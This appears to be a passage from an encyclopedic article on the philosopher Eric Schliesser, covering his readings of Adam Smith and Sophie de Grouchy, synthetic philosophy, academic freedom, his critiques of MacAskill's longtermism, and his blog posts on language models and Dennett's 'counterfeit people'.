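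If Smith explained property, moral rules and the division of labour by the same kind of slow process, that connects his ethics to his economics, but it does much less to connect either of them to his astronomy. Schliesser makes a stronger case for the unity of Smith's social thought than for the unity of all his thought. He also answered six other critics in the *Journal of Scottish Philosophy*, in a reply called *Author meets Critics* (2018).

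### Liberty and responsible speech

Schliesser thinks Smith's idea of liberty included not only freedom of contract but also owning oneself, exercising one's own judgment and being able to make meaningful choices about one's life. All of this requires the security that only the rule of law provides. Many admirers and critics of Smith assume he mainly meant freedom of contract, and Schliesser agrees that Smith defended that freedom and insisted on it for poor people in particular. Smith's attack on the English settlement laws fits Schliesser's broader reading well. Those laws let a parish remove a poor newcomer who had done nothing wrong, and Smith objected that this violated natural liberty, whether or not the man had a contract to work there.

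Schliesser's Smith is still wary of the law, because enforcing it is a form of violence and powerful people use the law for their own ends. He made an exception for regulation that favours workers, which he called "always just and equitable". He also hoped that economic growth would make people less dependent on masters and patrons, since he thought that only independent people can freely love one another. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog Marginal Revolution, calls Schliesser a "left Smithian". One of the blog's readers objected that freedom from interference with one's property, especially by government, is still central to Smith's idea of liberty, though not the whole of it. Schliesser could accept most of that, so they disagree mainly about emphasis.

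Schliesser bases what he calls responsible speech on the argument that if economists can foresee the effects of a merchant's investment, philosophers can foresee some of the effects of publishing a theory. He told Rhodes that for Smith, people should judge a theory by its truth and by the consequences of taking it as true, for instance when a government bases a policy on it. Smith was especially concerned about fanaticism, by which he meant stubborn loyalty to a faction, religion or ideology that makes violence more likely. He thought philosophers had a duty not to encourage it.

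Schliesser equates responsible speech with inductive risk, but inductive risk arises only from mistakes, so it gives a thinker a reason to demand more evidence before accepting a claim. Responsible speech also covers harm from true claims. Smith complained that his admiring account of Hume's death brought him ten times more abuse than his attack on Britain's whole commercial system. More evidence would not have spared him that abuse, since his readers were not complaining about a factual error.

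This makes the principle more troubling, because it seems to permit philosophers to hide the truth. Schliesser replies that Smith, like a hospital visitor, accepted no general duty to tell the whole truth, and that staying silent differs from telling the public a noble lie. Smith also doubted that a society could do without some superstition. Schliesser ends the book by calling it an open, empirical question whether a humane and stable political order could do without it.

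Ben-Moshe thinks Schliesser exaggerates the importance of superstition in Smith's moral theory. He counts only four supporting passages, including a rather trivial one about the ghosts said to haunt murderers. His criticism weakens the claim that superstition is essential to moral life. The argument for reticence can hold without that claim, because it requires only that Smith believed his own readers were superstitious.

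Smith thought that a person who unwillingly causes someone else's misfortune is not guilty but should still try to make amends. Schliesser extends the discussion to experts whose speech does harm even when they are careful. On this view, an economist whose honest advice put people out of work would owe them something, even if nobody could have given better advice.

Schliesser also finds limits to Smith's concern for the least powerful. Smith condemned slavery and consistently sided with the working poor, but the Atlantic empire he proposed was, in Schliesser's words, "systematically biased against non-white subjects". This bias counts against Smith by the standard of responsible speech, since the people his plan disadvantaged were among those least able to object.

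### Sophie de Grouchy's revision of sympathy

Schliesser edited *Sympathy: A History* (2015), a volume on a concept that philosophers, psychologists, economists and others have repeatedly adopted and dropped. He told Rhodes that people return to the concept whenever they see things act together rapidly at a distance and cannot find the mechanism, and that the word serves as a placeholder until someone finds one. Smith proposed imagination as the mechanism, arguing that nobody can feel another person's pain directly, so people imagine themselves in the other's situation.

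Sophie de Grouchy (1764–1822) thought Smith had described sympathy without finding its first cause. She was an aristocrat who sided with the republican Girondins in the French Revolution and translated works by Thomas Paine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sophie de Grouchy*, she also published republican articles anonymously and under pseudonyms, and helped write and edit the last work of her husband, the philosopher Condorcet. Most of her writings are lost. Her only surviving major philosophical work is the *Letters on Sympathy*, eight letters she published in 1798 with her translation of Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*.

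De Grouchy traces sympathy to infancy. A baby feels pleasure when its nurse feeds it and pain when it is hungry, and these feelings create its first tie to another person. It learns to associate its own pain with the nurse's. Everyone who survives infancy has depended on someone in this way, so everyone is capable of sympathy. This early dependence explains attachment to one person better than concern for strangers, and de Grouchy relies on reflection to extend sympathy further. Sympathy therefore needs cultivation, and a badly arranged society can stunt it.

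De Grouchy and Smith draw different lessons about inequality. Smith thought that people sympathise readily with the rich and powerful, and that this helps preserve social ranks. De Grouchy argued that inequality hinders the growth of sympathy and makes fruitful cooperation between the ranks unlikely or impossible. Both could be right, if the poor sympathise with the rich more than the rich do with the poor. But de Grouchy's view gives a reformer a much stronger reason to reduce inequality. Her circumstances may help explain the difference. According to *Cultivating Sympathy*, an essay on her reading of Smith, she read him through Rousseau and could not write about sympathy during the Terror without considering recent French politics.

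In 2008 Karin Brown edited a critical edition of the letters, *Sophie de Grouchy Letters on Sympathy (1798)*, which James McClellan translated into English. The philosopher Sandrine Bergès made a new translation for *Sophie de Grouchy's Letters on Sympathy* (2019), which she and Schliesser published with a glossary and a long introduction. They compare the letters closely with Smith's book, but also discuss de Grouchy's republicanism, legal philosophy, political economy and aesthetics, so readers can approach her as a political philosopher as well as a commentator on Smith. Schliesser has also edited two collections of essays that make the case for other works philosophers seldom read, *Ten Neglected Classics of Philosophy* (2016) and a second volume (2022).

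### Synthetic philosophy

Schliesser told Rhodes that he emphasised Smith's system partly because philosophers could learn from it. Experts today often have astounding technical skill in a narrow field, but he thinks their lack of a wider perspective makes their knowledge and moral judgment fragile. He wants some philosophers to connect different fields.

*Synthetic philosophy* (Schliesser, 2019) describes work that combines results from several specialised sciences into a coherent account of a complex system, and connects that account to the wider culture or to other philosophical projects. Schliesser took the name from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. His main examples are books on the evolution of minds by Peter Godfrey-Smith and by Daniel Dennett, who taught him at Tufts. Dennett argues that natural selection can give something a purpose that nobody had in mind, and that cultural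 evolution can do the same for social practices. Adam Smith said something similar about the division of labour.

Another example is Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which helped start the modern environmental movement. Carson drew on chemistry, genetics, entomology, forestry and many other sciences to show that well-meant, large-scale interventions often do unintended damage. She thought an informed bystander could often foresee the damage by looking beyond a single specialism. Schliesser notes that such foresight is a key feature of Smith's invisible hand. The synthetic philosopher is thus like the observer who can see what the merchant cannot. Schliesser concedes, however, that the chemical companies Carson criticised may already have known about the dangers, in which case ignorance was not the main problem.

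The idea attracted followers, including Catarina Dutilh Novaes, whose *A Plea for Synthetic Philosophy* recommended it to other philosophers. But Schliesser came to think that many readers, Dutilh Novaes among them, had overlooked half of it. In *X—Synthetic Philosophy* (2024) he argues that a synthesis also needs "integrative glue", a general theory or technique flexible enough to use in several sciences and rich enough to connect them. Darwinism did this for Dennett and Godfrey-Smith, and game theory or Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, could do it for others. Kevin Dorst, for example, uses Bayesian methods to argue that rational people can become polarised when their evidence is ambiguous, which bears on old questions about journalism and public opinion.

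Schliesser requires glue because it is a form of expertise that one person can teach another. Without it, he fears, philosophers will return to a romantic picture of themselves as geniuses who weave the sciences together. He sees this danger in the work of Philip Kitcher, who also uses the term "synthetic philosophy". In 2019 Schliesser described philosophy as an incubator of the sciences, but he now regards the belief that the sciences are philosophy's offspring as a myth that began with Plato. He prefers a passage in Plato's *Republic* where Socrates defers to Damon, a music theorist, on which rhythms encourage courage and order.

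Smith is an awkward model for synthetic philosophy under the stricter definition. Schliesser describes it as a phenomenon of the last two centuries, which is after Smith's time, and Smith was also reluctant to use mathematics in political economy. Smithian social explanation came closest to serving as his glue, since it is general enough to apply to language, property and trade. But it is a pattern of argument, and students could not train in it as they can in game theory.

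Anyone following Smith's example now would also need a job, and Schliesser admits that philosophy departments have no posts for synthetic philosophers. He also acknowledges that his models are two senior professors, an activist and a gentleman-scholar, Darwin. He expects departments to hire synthetic philosophers at first as philosophers of science, mind or biology, and hopes that they will find a place in interdisciplinary centres.

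## Blogging and public argument

Schliesser was writing the blog *Digressions & Impressions* by March 2014, first on Typepad and later on Substack. In October 2022 he was one of five new writers to join Crooked Timber, a group blog then nineteen years old, as Bertram announced in *Renewing Crooked Timber* (2022). He has written there about tariffs, housing prices, Jeffrey Epstein's role as a broker between money and science, and a utopian novel from 1975. Many of these posts begin with a passage from someone else's book, which he then examines in detail, and readers argue with him in the comments.

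### Academic freedom

In *Against Campus 'Debate'* (1 October 2025), Schliesser argues that academic freedom is distinct from free speech, although people who argue about what students and professors may say on campus often treat it as a kind of free speech. His reason is that most free-speech doctrines protect lying in politics, where the public occasionally even admires it, whereas lying in scholarship and teaching is "wholly incompatible with academic freedom".

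Psychologists sometimes deceive their subjects to learn something true, which seems to be a counterexample to the claim about scholarship. Schliesser stopped accepting such cases after the replication crisis, when many published findings in social science failed to replicate. Experimental economists had objected to deceiving subjects, and he thinks events proved them right, because researchers who were used to lying to subjects became less honest with one another too. He grants that deception probably did not cause the crisis. He may not need this history to answer the counterexample, because a psychologist who misleads a subject and then describes the deception in the published paper has not deceived any reader.

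Schliesser explained in March 2023 that Dutch law treats academic freedom as an extension of freedom of expression, which subjects it to all the limits employment law puts on speech at work. That month a judge allowed the University of Groningen to dismiss Susanne Täuber, an associate professor, because of a "disrupted employment relationship". Schliesser thought the reasons for the disruption showed how hollow Dutch academic freedom was. He prefers political theorist Jacob Levy's account, which starts from the university's commitment to discovering, passing on and preserving knowledge. Under that account, a court would have to consider whether a dismissal damaged scholarship, as well as whether colleagues could still work together.

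In June 2025 Schliesser found an older foundation for academic freedom in the *Authentica habita*, a privilege that Emperor Frederick Barbarossa granted in 1155 to scholars who left home to study. It promised them safe travel and a safe place to live, when Bologna had teachers of law but no university. He adds that anyone who has watched governments grant and revoke student visas will see why this mattered. The history suggests that academic freedom and free speech have different origins, but it gives little support to his claim about lying, because a promise of safe travel has nothing to do with honesty.

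Honesty is also a fairly weak requirement, since a philosopher can sincerely believe an argument that does harm once other people take it up. Academic freedom protects him even then, but under responsible speech, the duty that Schliesser finds in Smith, the philosopher should consider the harm as well. The two principles need not conflict, because academic freedom limits what an employer may punish, while responsible speech concerns what a thinker should weigh before publishing. Many philosophers would object that their job is to follow an argument wherever it leads, and that anyone who stops at unwelcome conclusions will miss some true ones.

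Schliesser does not want philosophers to be tamer. In early 2023 he described a familiar type, the funny and widely read contrarian who "ends up in race science and eugenics". He praised three other contrarians, Michael Della Rocca, Nathan Ballantyne and Elijah Millgram, who question the methods of analytic philosophy.

He has criticized teaching just as harshly. In *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education*, Schliesser (2023) called ChatGPT a bullshitter in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it produces statements without regard for their truth. It invented publications by Schliesser and, in January 2023, treated 2022 as the future. Yet American colleagues reported that it could write undergraduate papers worth a B-minus. Schliesser concluded that students must have been passing all along by writing tidy paragraphs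 without understanding much. One student who adored his lectures had admitted to passing his weekly quizzes without doing the reading.

He suspects that future politicians and executives noticed the same thing in their introductory courses and wrongly inferred that the humanities have no real expertise to teach. That would help explain why the humanities have so few influential supporters. He concedes that this may be the least important cause, and he has no direct evidence of what executives concluded from their college courses. His point about grading doesn't depend on this explanation, and it has become more pressing now that newer models write much better essays.

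### *What We Owe the Future*

Between November 2022 and March 2023, Schliesser wrote six posts about *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to help others that do the most good. In the book, MacAskill defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small change in the odds of extinction, or in the values that later generations inherit, might matter enormously.

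Schliesser began *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) with two ground rules. He would ignore the good that effective altruists do outside longtermism, which he called "mostly wonderful stuff", and MacAskill's association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed that month. His wording of the second rule still reminded readers that the movement had benefited from fraud. He praised MacAskill as an engaging writer who asks interesting social questions, and accepted that a book meant to build a movement need not meet the standards of a journal article. When a reader asked why the book was worth anyone's time, he said that MacAskill was at the centre of a growing and influential movement. That is a good reason by the standard of responsible speech, because a theory with followers has more effects for its proponents to answer for.

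Schliesser's first criticism concerns climate change. MacAskill considers what would happen if the planet warmed by seven to ten degrees. He says poor tropical countries, which did least to cause the warming, would suffer terribly, and calls this "a colossal injustice". He then returns to whether civilisation would collapse, and finds it hard to see how even this much warming could directly cause that. According to Schliesser, MacAskill confronts injustice nowhere else in the book, and this is the fault of his theory, in which the interests of an almost unlimited number of future people far outweigh those of anyone alive today. Because the theory is purely forward-looking, it also has no place for reparations, which will seldom be the most efficient use of money.

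The longtermist post *climate change and longtermism new book length report*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that the costs of climate change will fall disproportionately on poorer countries that have done the least to cause it. But acknowledging this injustice does not answer Schliesser's complaint, which is about what people owe the victims.

He also objects to MacAskill's handling of risk. MacAskill thinks efforts to end carbon emissions could stall because international cooperation breaks down or because technology stagnates, and he puts each risk at about one in three. Schliesser points out that MacAskill treats the two risks as independent. If they are, the chance of both is about one in nine. If a single cause, such as a war between great powers, would produce both, the chance could be as high as one in three.

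MacAskill reports a 23 per cent chance of a third world war by 2050 and says that such a war would raise other risks. Schliesser therefore thinks MacAskill's figures for other dangers, such as 1 per cent for engineered pandemics, are too optimistic. This does not quite follow, because correlation makes disasters more likely to happen together, but each estimate can still be right if it already averages over futures with and without a war. Readers cannot easily check whether MacAskill's estimates do this, because much of his working is in papers cited on websites that his endnotes mention.

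Schliesser complains that MacAskill has no theory of international institutions, which partly determine whether the great powers go to war. This is a fairer criticism of MacAskill's book than of longtermism, because Barrett and Schmidt discuss institutions, justice and legitimacy directly in *Longtermist political philosophy*.

Schliesser (2022) argues in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill's history of abolition has the same gap. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery and whose portrait stands beside MacAskill's monitor. MacAskill mentions neither Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, nor Abraham Lincoln, and Schliesser could not recall any mention of the American Civil War. MacAskill's focus is partly defensible because he wanted to know whether abolition was bound to happen, and it is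 harder to explain why people who profited from slavery turned against it than why enslaved people resisted. That is a good reason to study Lay, but not to make him the model of how to change society, since slavery in Haiti and the United States ended in war.

Schliesser also checks endnotes. MacAskill writes that the uniformity of the world's response to Covid-19 was responsible for millions of deaths. Schliesser followed the nearest citation to a blog post by the economist John Cochrane, who had not made that claim.

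MacAskill's case for acting now depends on comparing history to molten glass. He thinks society can still take many shapes but may at some point set. He calls this "lock-in" and worries most about artificial intelligence, which could give one set of values influence for millions of years. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that MacAskill has no measure of how malleable society is now, and elsewhere worries that the world is converging on a single culture. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical variety. Schliesser, who teaches that period every year, tells his students it is also called the Warring States. To him, variety seems to do well where no empire can impose its values, so anyone who wants to preserve it should study the institutions that prevent empire. He adds that new technology can also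 increase variety, as writing did.

Schliesser sees a further weakness in the argument about AI. MacAskill cites a paper in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution that can defend itself indefinitely. Schliesser finds it utopian to expect such agreement while climate change is putting those powers under strain. A longtermist could answer that one power might defeat the others, since most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in came about through conquest, as Schliesser himself notes.

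MacAskill also fears stagnation, because new ideas are getting harder to find and falling birth rates will leave fewer people to look for them. He relies here on the economist Chad Jones, who warned in a key paper that his results "are not a forecast". Schliesser also argues that if more researchers mean more ideas, educating much of the world to Switzerland's level would be well worth doing, yet MacAskill gives little attention in the book to the development of poor countries.

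Schliesser calls lock-in the project of "team evil", since it has mostly been the work of conquerors, and advises MacAskill not to join. MacAskill largely agrees, writing that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better than locking in open-minded values. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes MacAskill's ideal of a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and can think about its values. Humanity could even decide at the end of this period never to leave Earth, according to *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a reply to another critic.

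Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, discusses the ethics of actions that affect who is born and how many people there are. MacAskill thinks that more people with good lives make the world better, and he encourages having children. Schliesser doubts that anyone can make the necessary calculations. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the odds of a European war or the price of copper twenty years later. MacAskill gives numerical estimates for far more distant matters, and also thinks nobody could reasonably put the chance of artificial general intelligence within fifty years below 10 per cent. AI has advanced so quickly since he made that claim that 10 per cent now looks cautious, but one correct estimate would not show that anyone can calculate the value of distant centuries.

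Schliesser also worries that population ethics "generates an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices". He notes that people who took up the subject in the past mostly worried about the children of the poor, the Irish and the Jews. A reader who signs as engels asked whether environmental ethics, by the same reasoning, generates an unhealthy interest in what people consume. This is a good reply, because philosophers can hardly refuse to discuss choices that affect others, and Schliesser concedes that ignoring population is also a policy. His argument survives only as an application of responsible speech. Given the subject's record, a philosopher who takes it up can foresee misuse and should spell out what he would forbid.

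MacAskill says that governments should not ban abortion or limit access to contraception. Schliesser replies that governments could still favour some parents over others, and suspects that MacAskill is silent about this for strategic reasons. Schliesser's only evidence for this motive is the silence itself, and MacAskill has said that he rejects the idea that the ends always justify the means.

By March 2023 Schliesser thought longtermists did not understand why they made people so angry. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Schliesser, 2023) starts from the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's view that the worst fate is having to act against one's conscience. Schliesser needs only the weaker claim that this is very bad. MacAskill hopes to shape humanity's values without anyone's consent, and many people will find some of his aims repugnant. He wants to preserve a plurality of values,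 but he wants them to be open-minded and exploratory, and many people hold values that are neither. Schliesser expects this to provoke indignation and then political resistance.

This argument is weak as an objection to MacAskill's right to campaign, because it would also count against Benjamin Lay's campaign against slavery among the Quakers. Nobody authorised Lay to change their views either, and the slaveholders among them had grounds to feel insulted. The argument is much stronger as a prediction of backlash, which a movement that judges actions by their consequences cannot easily dismiss.

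### Language models and counterfeit people

Schliesser returned to AI twice that spring. *On Large Language Models' Delirium (with Hume and Foucault)* (2023) opens with the passage in the *Treatise* where Hume reasons himself into despair and "delirium", then recovers over a game of backgammon. Schliesser stresses that, on his reading, a properly working faculty of reason produces such tensions when it examines itself.

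The other post is about his old teacher Dennett, who had warned in *The Atlantic* that AI lets anyone make "counterfeit people". The warning rests on Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting and explaining something by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. People do this almost automatically with anything that seems to talk sensibly, and even experts find it hard to stop. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, adds that something can be easy to predict in this way without being a person, but people tend to conclude that it is one, and companies can design products that encourage them to do so.

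He calls this part of a "road to serfdom" thesis, borrowing the title of Friedrich Hayek's 1944 book. In such a thesis, decision-makers cause a loss of political and economic freedom that they do not intend but the right observer can foresee. The loss takes more than a year or two but less than a lifetime. Smith's merchant was in much the same position, except that his unintended effect was good. In the full thesis, people also try to ward off the danger and, in doing so, lock in something worse. Schliesser fears this too, because governments frightened of deception could build a surveillance society to check who is human. He wanted lawmakers to start hearing expert testimony at once so they could weigh both dangers.

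Dennett had compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money, which he said undermines the trust that society depends on. Schliesser doubted this claim about the history of money. He thought that forgery mainly harmed rulers, who wanted to control the currency in which they collected taxes, and that forged coins sometimes helped trade when silver was short. A reader, Tim Worstall, pointed out that this treats two crimes as one. Coins made of cheap metal destroy confidence, while good coins from an unauthorised mint only cost the king his fee. Schliesser accepted the point, which supports Dennett's comparison, since a fake person is more like a coin of cheap metal.

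Schliesser also took some comfort in knowing that politicians still vote and couples still marry in person. Another reader, Paul Davis, replied that school boards had moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic and that some people wanted to keep the option.

Schliesser is less worried than Dennett about democracy because he never thought it depended on well-informed voters. In his view, parties, newspapers, interest groups and civil servants make up, imperfectly, for what voters do not know. He thought Dennett's warning had received too little attention because it competed with the much better-funded fear that AI will wipe out humanity, which he called "a lot more far-fetched" without giving an argument.

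At the end of the post he suggests that longtermists might not mind counterfeit people at all. Modern longtermism, he writes, "seems to be committed" to granting personhood or moral worth to anything that the intentional stance fits. This is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's book, whose argument rests mainly on wellbeing. A longtermist can take the intentional stance toward a chess program, predicting its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without believing that its life could go well or badly.
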